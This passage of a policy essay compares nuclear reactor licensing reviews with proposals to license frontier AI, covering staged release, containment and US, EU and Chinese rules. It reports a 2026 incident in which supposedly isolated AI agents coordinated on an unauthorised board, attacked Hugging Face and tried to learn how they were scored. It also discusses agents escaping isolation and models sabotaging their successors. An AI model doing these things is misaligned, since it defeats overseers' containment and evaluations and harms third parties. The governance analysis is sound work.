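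Lyman is right that the EBR-II tests don't settle how a much larger reactor with the opposite response to boiling would behave. But a full-size prototype might not settle it either, because nobody would deliberately boil the sodium throughout a working core. The PRISM plan likewise left the most damaging events to analysis and laboratory tests. Lyman's proposal for extra safety equipment seems stronger than his proposal to wait. The first commercial unit could have backup cooling while engineers tested its passive system, and the owner could leave the backup out of later units if the results were good.

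### Smaller and simpler test reactors

Kairos Power chose a cheaper approach, a test reactor called Hermes that is cooled by molten fluoride salt and is about a tenth the size of the planned commercial plant. The NRC issued a construction permit in December 2023, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Modular Reactor Racing Form* (2026). Section 50.43(e) applies only to commercial reactors, so Hermes isn't a prototype plant in the legal sense. Kairos can still use data from Hermes to support a commercial application, but it has to show how the results apply to a bigger reactor.

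Size matters especially for passive cooling. If two reactors have the same shape and produce the same power per litre, one with ten times the power is about 2.15 times as wide and has about 4.6 times the surface area, so each square metre must carry away more than twice as much heat. A small reactor could cool itself easily while the large one overheated. Engineers can therefore learn more from Hermes about the salt, the fuel and corrosion than about how the large plant would cool itself.

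The Energy Department has moved faster with its reactor pilot programme, which authorises test reactors without an NRC licence. A presidential order set a goal of three reactors reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction just sustains itself, by July 4, 2026. The department announced Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 as the first, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 as the second (Department of Energy, 2026) and Deployable Energy's Unity as the third (Department of Energy, 2026). With Unity, the administration met its self-set goal (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026, *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*). Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X became the fourth reactor to reach criticality (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*).

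These results are real progress but limited evidence about safety. According to the Department of Energy (2026), at least three of the four, including Aalo-X, were zero-power demonstrations, in which the chain reaction runs but produces almost no heat. Engineers can use them to check their calculations of the core's physics, such as how strongly the control rods affect the chain reaction, but they learn almost nothing about cooling, decay heat or ageing fuel. In a normal plant, this test would be one of the first steps of start-up.

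*DOE STD 1271 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy's standard for authorising reactors, states that the department wants its authorisations to help developers get commercial licences later. The October rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets applicants cite these authorisations, but they must match each earlier finding to an NRC requirement, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explained at the proposal stage.

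Under that approach, a zero-power run should count as evidence about the core's physics and little else. The NRC also has reason to check the department's judgement independently, because the department was trying to meet a political deadline. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because one agency had been both promoting and regulating reactors.

### Matching the conditions to AI

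An AI authority could license a new system under similar conditions. Each condition should have a result that would justify loosening it.

| Reactor condition | AI measure | Evidence for loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote site | Run the model on computers isolated from the internet and company systems | Skilled testers and the model itself fail to find a way out |
| Additional safety systems | Require a person to approve risky actions | Reviewers rarely overrule the model and reliably catch planted errors |
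| Additional emergency preparations | Prepare to shut down every copy and warn affected people | Staff succeed in unannounced drills |
| Start-up in steps | Begin with selected users and add larger groups | Few serious incidents, at rates close to the developer's forecast |
| Operating limits | Restrict permissions, spending and the number of copies | The model stays within its limits when a task tempts it to exceed them |
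| Short licence | Let approval expire after, say, six months | A new review covers incidents, updates and changes in use |

Staged testing should be cheaper and faster for AI than for reactors. A reactor developer may have to spend billions on a prototype and wait years for results. An AI developer can test the finished model with a few thousand users and give it wider permissions later without rebuilding anything. If the model causes trouble, the developer can withdraw those permissions within minutes, provided it still controls the system. Cost, which has kept reactor developers away from prototypes, is therefore a much weaker objection for AI, though months of restricted sales could still be expensive in a competitive market.

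OpenAI used staged release in 2019 for its text-generating model GPT-2, publishing four sizes between February and November and looking for misuse between releases. Because it published the weights each time, it could delay the next release but could not withdraw earlier ones. A developer that offers a model through its own servers has much more control, since it can restrict or withdraw the model after release.

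### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah began a small staged approval on October 5, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the state would let an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

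The first stage is especially useful because it reveals the system's mistakes before they reach patients. If the doctor changes six of the first 100 prescriptions, the state learns about six errors that may have harmed nobody. A reactor operator can't usually learn about errors this safely. The narrow choice of drugs also limits the harm if both the system and the doctor make a mistake.

The patient numbers provide weaker evidence. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error are consistent with an error rate of up to 3 percent, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6 percent. The record could also look better than it should if doctors start approving prescriptions without reading them carefully. The state could check for this by occasionally inserting a wrong prescription to see if the doctor notices.

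Checking a weekly sample can leave a fault undetected for some time. Suppose the system later issues 400 prescriptions a week, one in 200 is wrong, and the doctor checks 20. Two patients a week would get a wrong prescription, but the doctor would see one only about every ten weeks. This may be tolerable for acne cream, but a state shouldn't use the same thresholds for heart drugs. The number of patients in each stage should depend on how much harm an error could do and how quickly anyone would notice it.

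### A wait before using new models for research

Staging can also begin inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable. Anthropic is treating the wait as an experiment.

A restriction makes sense here, because a model that helps build its successor could pass on a flaw or sabotage the work. Two weeks is much longer than the three days Apollo had to test GPT-6 Astra, but it is short compared with the time some problems take to appear. If staff used the model for other work during the wait, a problem that arises on average once every 100 days would have about a 13 percent chance of appearing before the wait ended.

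A reactor prototype's conditions stay in place until tests justify removing them. If Anthropic's restriction ends after 14 days regardless of the test results, it gives testers time but doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on their findings. A licensing authority could keep the minimum wait and require the developer to pass specified tests before research begins.

### When the test itself causes the accident

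The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents, before any decision about their release. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

Containment failed during a test that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in. Licensing that applied only at public release would have come too late. An authority would also need rules for dangerous tests, just as the NRC licenses research reactors.

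The incident also shows a limit of the comparison with remote siting. Thirty miles of empty land protect a town however the reactor fails, but an AI system's isolation depends on software, network settings and people, and a capable agent can look for weaknesses in all three. Physically separating the system from outside networks is stronger protection than a software rule, but it makes some tests less realistic because many real tasks require internet access.

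Under the PRISM reviewers' principle, a developer shouldn't let the safety of a test depend entirely on an untested barrier. Human attackers and weaker models could try to get through the barrier first. After that, the developer could run one copy of the new model, then ten, then 100, with staff checking the logs before each increase. A single copy might still find a way out, but it couldn't share the discovery with hundreds of others. The developer would also need a way to cut off every copy without relying on the network or software the copies use.

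### Stolen weights and internal use

All these conditions control access to the model. If someone steals the weights, they can run the model without the user limits, the monitors or the expiry date. A reactor operator faces no close equivalent, because nobody can quickly copy a working plant. The developer therefore needs its strongest security as soon as the weights exist, even if only ten people are allowed to use them. If the authority waits until the last stage of release to check security, someone may already have stolen the weights.

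Publishing a model's weights moves it from restricted to unrestricted use in one step. A licensing authority could make publication the last stage, after a period of use on the developer's own servers. The record from that period would still be incomplete, because people who download the weights can remove safeguards that worked while the model ran on those servers.

Internal use creates a different gap, because a duty tied to a model's release, such as California's requirement to report on new models, doesn't apply while a company uses the model only internally. A reactor owner, by contrast, needs permission to load fuel even if it plans to use all the electricity itself. If a company ran 100,000 copies of a model on its own research for six months, it would in effect be operating the system at full scale without a licence. The model could still harm the public if it escaped, helped to attack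 another company or left hidden flaws in its successors.

Developers need to use a model to find out whether it is safe, so requiring full approval before the first test would make the necessary evidence impossible to collect. An authority could instead borrow from reactor start-up and issue a limited permit for short, isolated test runs, with a fixed number of copies and no real work. The developer would need wider permission before the model could write code that the company used, run for days without supervision or access the weights of other models. These limits depend on what the model can do and access, so a company couldn't avoid them by calling everyday use an extended test.

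Checking that a developer runs only permitted tests would be harder than inspecting a power plant, because a data centre running those tests looks much the same from outside as one running thousands of unapproved agents. The authority would need access to internal logs and staff, and a developer could reasonably worry that this access would expose trade secrets or give attackers another way to reach its model.

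### Harms that appear only at scale

A full-size reactor prototype produces as much heat and radioactive material as a full-size plant, but an AI system with 1,000 users doesn't have the same effects on the world as one with 100 million, even if it uses the same weights. Selected users are also likely to be more skilled and careful than the public, and few of them will be trying to misuse the system.

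Some failures happen only when several copies of a system interact. The number of possible pairs among n agents is n × (n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n. A thousand agents make about 500,000 pairs, and a million agents make about 500 billion. Suppose each pair has a one in ten billion chance per day of setting off a serious failure. Such a failure would happen about once in 55 years with 1,000 agents and about 50 times a day with a million. Real agents won't all meet one another, so the increase would usually be smaller, but a careful trial with 1,000 agents could still miss the problem.

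Reactor regulators have faced a similar problem. The PRISM reviewers questioned whether a single module could represent a plant with nine, and the NRC's roadmap says that modules sharing equipment may need to be tested together. An AI developer could similarly connect many copies in a simulated economy or office before letting them interact in the real world. The simulation would reveal some interactions, but it would leave out other companies' agents and people who had found new ways to exploit the copies.

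A two-week trial would also miss effects that build up slowly, just as a test of a reactor with fresh fuel would miss the effects of ageing fuel. An agent might start with no stored memories and few passwords, and its users might check all its work. After a year it could have stored a company's secrets, have access to dozens of accounts and work almost unchecked. Models change too often for every version to go through years of restricted use, but an authority could restrict a particular use, such as running a company's payments, and keep those restrictions in place when developers replace the model. Each replacement would still need its own tests, and a major change could send the system back to an earlier stage.

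The authority could also limit how fast a system grows. Going from 1,000 users to 10,000 and then 100,000 gives people more chances to notice an unexpected effect than going directly to 100 million. Each pause has to be long enough for harm to appear and for someone to report it, which could take hours for a crashed website and months for a hidden flaw in software. The developer would also have to be able to go back a step. This becomes harder as customers come to depend on the system, because switching it off could then cause serious harm.

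## What happened when regulators reviewed new reactor designs

The NRC has rarely had to judge a commercial power plant with an unusual design. Three recent cases had different outcomes. The agency denied Oklo's application in 2022, certified NuScale's design in 2023 and gave TerraPower a permit to build in 2026.

### Oklo's Aurora

Oklo wanted to build Aurora, a very small reactor producing about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, at Idaho National Laboratory. It would have used heat pipes, sealed tubes that carry heat by evaporating and condensing a liquid, instead of pumped coolant. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, Oklo applied in March 2020 for a combined licence to build and operate the reactor, and this was the first such application for an advanced reactor that the NRC accepted for review.

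Oklo built its safety argument around the "maximum credible accident", the worst one it thought could plausibly happen. It concluded that Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the chain reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. This might be true for such a small reactor, but the argument depends on having picked the right accident, and Oklo had invented its own method for picking it. Andrea Veil, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, wrote in *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) that Oklo had not given enough technical detail to explain how it reached these results.

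NRC staff saw the gaps in Oklo's application within three months. Normally they would have listed the gaps and given the company up to about six months to fill them before accepting the application. Instead they accepted it under a new two-step process and set aside five months to settle four basic questions, including the choice of accident and the classification of equipment. They and Oklo fully settled only the question of which regulations applied.

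Oklo answered written questions in October 2020, asked for a pause in December and submitted two reports on its methods the following July. The NRC staff found that the reports described concepts rather than methods that another engineer could repeat. The staff listed eight areas that needed more information and discussed them with Oklo at three public meetings, but the revised reports added nothing of substance. The NRC denied the application almost 22 months after Oklo submitted it (NRC (2022)).

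Oklo had talked to NRC staff before applying and had tried an early version of NEI 18-04, the industry method for selecting accidents. It then used a different method, left out the staff's feedback and changed the design. Its chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, told Morning Consult that he was disappointed in the NRC's communication because the staff had seemed enthusiastic at a meeting in November. After so many written requests, Oklo must have known what was missing, but because the meetings were friendly, it may not have realized how close it was to a refusal.

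The NRC denied Oklo's application for the Aurora reactor without deciding whether the reactor was safe, so the denial is evidence only about the application. Oklo was free to apply again.

### NuScale's six years and $500 million

People often say that NuScale's review took seven years and cost $500 million. Both figures are misleading.

NuScale applied for design certification on the last day of 2016, and NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). The NRC counts those 44 months as meeting a 42-month schedule, presumably because the clock started when it accepted the application. It certified the design in January 2023, about six years after NuScale applied (McDermott, 2023). Roughly 40 percent of that time came after the safety review, while the NRC turned its approval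 into a regulation. A faster rulemaking could have saved many months without shortening the technical work. The process took more than ten years counting from 2012, when NuScale sent the NRC a list of rules that its design did not fit.

NuScale says it spent $500 million and 2 million hours of labour developing the information for its application (World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*). NRC staff worked between 108,000 and 257,104 hours on each of six earlier design certifications, with an average of 179,395. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average comes to about $57 million and the highest to about $82 million. That suggests the NRC's fees were perhaps a tenth to a sixth of NuScale's figure. Regulation did not cause all the other spending, since a company has to design and test a reactor anyway to make it work. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on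 Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) made the same point about an $800 million estimate for another design.

NuScale's main novelty was that gravity and natural circulation cooled the core, so the plant did not need safety-grade electric power. Its evidence included results from the scaled-down test rig in Oregon. But when the company applied, it had not finished designing the piping or testing a new valve meant to stop the emergency cooling system from opening at the wrong moment. The tests led to many design changes during the review. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues, including the boron problem and possible unstable flow in the steam generators. NuScale asked for 60 days to answer each written question, twice what the NRC had proposed, and met that limit about 70 percent of the time.

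The NRC also criticised its own reviews. It had divided the work among many branches, and reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the plant's safety. For example, nobody could sensibly judge the chapter on electric power until other reviewers had worked out whether the plant needed any power to stay safe.

The NRC approved NuScale's next design, a larger version, in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. According to Atomic Insights' *Why did the Carbon Free Power Project get cancelled?*, the project that was supposed to build the first NuScale plant ended before construction began. The certified design therefore has no operating record.

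### TerraPower's Kemmerer plant

TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a Natrium reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming. Liquid sodium cools the core and passes its heat to molten salt, which carries it to storage tanks and turbines in a separate part of the site, so trouble with the turbines should not affect the reactor. The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) notes that earlier reactors, above all EBR-II in Idaho, had demonstrated most of Natrium's key features individually, but that no single plant had combined them all. Past experience could therefore support the individual features much better than their combination.

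This was the first power reactor application to use NEI 18-04. TerraPower's preliminary risk assessment covered faults inside the plant at full power, at low power and during shutdown. TerraPower found that moving fuel was the most likely way to release radioactive material, ahead of an accident in the running reactor. It estimated that disturbances that would boil the sodium or melt much of the fuel were so rare that it left them off the list of licensing basis events.

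That result is weaker than it looks because the assessment did not yet include internal fires, floods, high winds or earthquakes, which can break several systems at once. The staff accepted this gap at this stage but partly made up for it by considering several failures from one earthquake and estimating the radiation doses if nothing reduced them. TerraPower then tightened the earthquake requirements for some equipment and for pipes containing sodium.

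The plant will also use "functional containment" instead of a conventional containment building. This is a series of barriers that includes the metal around the fuel, the boundary of the coolant system and part of the building above the reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* observed that some of these barriers could leak more than those in earlier sodium-cooled designs. The committee expected Natrium's other safety improvements to outweigh this, and supported the permit. It also listed matters that need special attention before the plant can operate.

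| Open question | What TerraPower still has to provide |
|---|---|
| Functional containment | Accident analyses showing that the barriers hold in enough material |
| Passive cooling | Tested models of the flow, and a way to keep long air passages from being blocked |
| Sodium fires | Models of how fires spread, and a full fire protection programme |
| Sodium meeting salt in the heat exchanger | Research on the reaction and on detecting leaks |
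| Sudden increases in power | Estimates of uncertainty, and proof that a violent core accident is too unlikely to design for |
| Overall risk | A complete assessment that includes earthquakes, fires, floods and wind |

The commissioners authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, just over 23 months after TerraPower applied. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, they stated that their decision did not approve the design. They found that TerraPower had described the design adequately and had a reasonable plan for resolving the open questions by the end of construction, which it expects in February 2031. They also found that the company could build and operate the plant at the proposed site without undue risk to the public. The permit requires annual reports on the heat exchanger research, so staff can find problems before TerraPower applies to operate the plant.

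The speeds of these reviews aren't directly comparable because the companies asked for different things. NuScale wanted a lasting approval of a nearly complete design, while TerraPower wanted permission to start building a preliminary one. Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of the technology, the applicant and the regulator. None of them shows whether an approved design runs safely, since no plant is yet operating with either NuScale's or TerraPower's design. Even ten accident-free years at three plants would only show, by the rule of three, that severe accidents happen less than about once in ten reactor-years.

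### Executive Order 14300

President Trump set out to make such reviews faster in May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), requires the NRC to:

- decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on one to keep an existing reactor running
- cap its hourly fees as a way of enforcing the deadlines
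- rewrite its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months
- cut staff overall, though the teams that license new reactors may grow
- shrink its advisory committee to the legal minimum
- set strict limits on when it can demand design changes after construction has begun.

The NRC must consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security as well as safety. Part of this requirement came from Congress, which in 2024 told the agency not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

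The deadline for the final rules was 23 November 2026. A month earlier, the NRC had only just finalised its first major reactor rule under the order, which covered demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026).

### Did regulation stall nuclear power?

To support the order, Trump said that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. The NRC has authorised far fewer since, and only two of those have started commercial operation. He blamed the NRC's slow reviews, its hourly fees and its attempts to protect people from the most remote risks while ignoring harms such as air pollution from other energy sources.

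By 2022 the NRC had completed its reviews of combined licence applications for 14 new reactors, but only two of those reactors are running. The other 12 also got through review, so slow licensing cannot be the whole explanation. High construction costs probably mattered more. Reformers can reply that strict rules raise those costs too, and that some companies never apply because they expect a long and expensive review. Both points are plausible, but a count of finished plants cannot confirm them because it does not separate the regulator's effect from other causes.

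Delay can be expensive. If NuScale's investors wanted a return of 10 percent a year on $500 million, each year of waiting would have cost them $50 million, nearly as much as the NRC's fees for an average certification.

The NRC's own account of the NuScale review is better evidence for the reformers. Most of the agency's earlier reviews of new reactors had overrun their schedules or used a lot of staff time, and the agency had not routinely set budgets for them. NuScale complained that demands grew from one applicant to the next whether or not they improved safety, and it asked for a formal way to appeal the staff's interpretations. The NRC refused because companies can already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners.

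The reviews of NuScale's second design and of Kemmerer both finished early, which suggests the older schedules had some slack. The NRC approved the NuScale design in the same month that Trump signed the order, so it had started to speed up without the order. The claim that slow reviews kept safer reactors from being built is harder to judge, because it assumes the new designs are as safe in use as on paper.

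### Speed and independent judgement

The NRC originally expected the Kemmerer safety review to take 27 months, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*. The staff finished about nine months early. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025), Edwin Lyman argued that they could have done so only by ignoring or deferring serious safety issues. His best evidence is the staff's admission that they had not finally determined whether the functional containment was adequate. If it later proves inadequate, he wrote, adding a real containment building to a half-built plant would be "utterly impractical".

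NRC staff credited the early finish to a small core team, more audits and shorter reports. They also asked the agency's lawyers to concentrate on the riskiest parts of the review and to skip others. They said the order did not apply to Kemmerer, though they also presented their speed as a response to it. Political pressure therefore probably had some influence, though nobody can say how much. But the independent advisory committee agreed that the open questions could wait, and Lyman objected mainly to what the staff left undecided, without identifying a specific calculation they got wrong.

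The NuScale review offers stronger evidence against a fixed limit. The advisory committee pressed its concern about boron in 2020, more than three years after the company applied. An 18-month limit would have required the NRC to decide by mid-2018, and it might have approved a design in which the chain reaction could restart after an accident. A complete application might have revealed the problem sooner, and the order lets the NRC pause the deadline when the applicant is at fault. But reviewers can take time to notice a difficult interaction even when nobody is at fault.

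Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also point to a conflict of interest. AI companies want nuclear power for their data centres within a few years, and some have invested in the firms that would supply it. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this pressures regulators to abandon established radiation limits without a tested replacement. They also object to using language models to write licensing documents. Engineers come to understand a plant partly by working out why it is safe, and a generated document could look complete even if nobody had done that work. This worry is reasonable, but it seems to apply less to a model that formats tables or searches old files than to one that writes the safety argument.

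The order's limit on design changes is the part most likely to weaken the NRC's judgement. A construction permit makes sense for an unfinished design only if the regulator can still insist on changes later. If the NRC postpones hard questions until the plant is nearly complete, and must also meet a stricter test before demanding changes, it will find it much harder to refuse TerraPower over the questions still open. The unions in the Detroit case feared that money already spent would make refusal harder in the same way. The law still requires a full safety finding before operation, which protects the public as long as the commissioners are willing to refuse permission to operate.

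### When the applicant knows more than the regulator

Every applicant knew its design far better than the NRC did, just as an AI developer would know its model better than any regulator. Discussions between the applicant and the regulator before the application can narrow that gap. TerraPower asked the NRC to check a draft five months before it applied (NRC's *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report for Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1* (2024)), and submitted reports on particular methods that the staff could review separately. Oklo's meetings with the NRC achieved much less because its application did not reflect what was discussed. A regulator could therefore require each applicant to list the advice it received, how it responded and what it has changed since. For an AI model, those changes would have to include further training and new tools.

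The power to refuse an incomplete application is valuable because the regulator does not have to prove that the system is dangerous. Oklo claimed that its reactor was too small to need safety-related equipment. An AI developer might similarly claim that its model is too weak to do serious harm. In both cases the regulator can ask for enough detail to repeat the analysis, and end the review if the applicant does not supply it. Refusing early also helps the applicant. Oklo might have lost less time if the staff had returned its application in June 2020. The regulator can still have a deadline, provided that the time limit starts only once the application is complete and that missing it does not lead to automatic approval.

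Staged approval lets a company make progress while some questions are open, but the regulator should first settle whatever would be hardest to change later. At Kemmerer, TerraPower could probably redesign a heat exchanger during construction more easily than add a containment building. By that reasoning, the NRC should have reached a firmer view on containment before it issued the permit. An AI authority could leave the wording of a warning until after a limited release, but it should decide whether a model's weights may be published before anyone publishes them.

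Independent experts are most useful when they can follow a problem across specialities, as the advisory committee did with NuScale's boron. The rule narrows the committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described this as a way to make timely decisions while keeping the committee's expertise where it matters most (Newsroom America). That could work if the committee decides what counts as novel. If the staff or the applicant decides, the committee may never review a part that looks familiar but behaves differently in a new plant.

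## What AI law requires before release and what licensing would add

The NRC could refuse Oklo's application without proving that the reactor was dangerous. As of December 2026, no regulator in the United States or the European Union has that power over a frontier AI model. Developers must assess their models and publish or file documents about them, but they can release a model without waiting for approval. China requires something close to permission, but bases the decision mostly on the content of a chatbot's output.

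### Duties before release

| Place | What the developer must do | Can anyone refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission of a model with "systemic risk", test it, reduce serious risks and secure it. Companies that follow the Code of Practice also send in a safety report by release | No, but the Commission can later order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
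| California | Publish a report on the model before or at release. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
| New York | Duties close to California's, starting on 1 January 2027 | No |
| China | Assess the security of a service for the public and file it with the cyberspace regulator | In practice yes, because the service cannot open until the regulator accepts the filing |

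The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has to make its case when people are already using the model, and a recall cannot remove copies of the weights that they have downloaded.

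The basis of China's system is its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, which cover services that could influence public opinion but not models that a company uses only internally. Formally, a company only has to file information, but officials also put questions to the model themselves and can refuse permission by holding up the filing. Under a 2024 technical document, companies should sample at least 1,000 test questions, and a model is acceptable if 90 percent of its answers pass. The questions are mostly about banned political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, so the results are little help in judging the risk of catastrophe. A 10 percent failure rate may be tolerable for the topics tested, but it would be useless as a limit on help with biological weapons.

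### What Washington can do without a licensing law

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order sets up a voluntary scheme instead. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

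Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train on it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. A hacking test also reveals little about biological weapons or deception. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

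Later in June the Commerce Department halted two models anyway, putting export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after officials learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

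Export controls are a poor substitute for a licence. Officials acted on a report about a model that was already available, and no licensing rule had set out in advance what Anthropic would have to show. The episode also suggests that companies would not simply be left alone without licensing, since an alarmed government will probably find some power it can use. A company might prefer to know the requirements beforehand.

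At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the audits are to be independent, and Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord is voluntary, a company could ignore a bad audit without breaking the law.

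### The bills in Congress

None of the following proposals has become law.

| Proposal | Evidence it would demand | Who would judge it | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Safety framework, report on each model, yearly audit, continuing outside assessment of the biggest developers | Private verifiers that a Commerce Department official licenses | Emergency orders |
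| SAFE AI Act (House outline, November 2026) | Safety framework, incident reports, an outside check | Outside reviewers, with government oversight | Emergency orders |
| Senate draft (reported in September 2026) | Design aimed at preventing catastrophe, plus tests | Still in dispute | The government could block a release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, 2025) | The model itself, for testing before sale | Energy Department | Fines for developers that don't take part |
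| Kill-switch bill (House, July 2026) | A working way to shut the model down | Department of Homeland Security | Emergency orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | None would be enough for a banned system | Presumably a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Prohibition of the whole class |

The most detailed of these is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with Lori Trahan and others. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it by the time of release. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in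 AI spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that checks whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

The bill would license the verifiers who inspect models, but not the models themselves. It also sets an unusual standard for safeguards, which must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with no limit on the risk itself. A verifier who expected a model to cure several cancers could accept a higher chance of mass death than any frequency-consequence target would allow. The estimate of benefits would probably come mainly from the developer.

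The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

That burden of proof is the main difference from a licence. If the available tests were too poor to show whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, the Secretary would have little basis for finding an imminent risk, so the release would go ahead.

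In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the House to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy says companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). That is close to the principle behind a licence, but the sponsors describe a power to stop models only in emergencies.

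The Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block releases, and that companies could challenge those blocks in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz has separately blocked a bill that would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days of access to models.

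The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025, and its fines would start at $1 million a day (Legisletter's *S. 2938*, 2025). It would require developers to take part in the tests, but it leaves any requirement to pass them to a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days, which could include licensing (MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*).

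The simplest proposal is a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch, with fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking one and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. A regulator could test the switch with a drill, so this is one of the few requirements here that doesn't depend on better science. The switch would do nothing about a model whose weights someone had already stolen.

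### California's next step

California may act before Congress. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November 18. Under them, the state rather than the companies would write baseline standards, and independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for this, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a registry of AI auditors.

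The recommendations are a change of direction for Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024 and revived parts of it in a September order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Mandatory testing becomes licensing only if a system must pass before release, and the legislature would still have to decide whether to require that.

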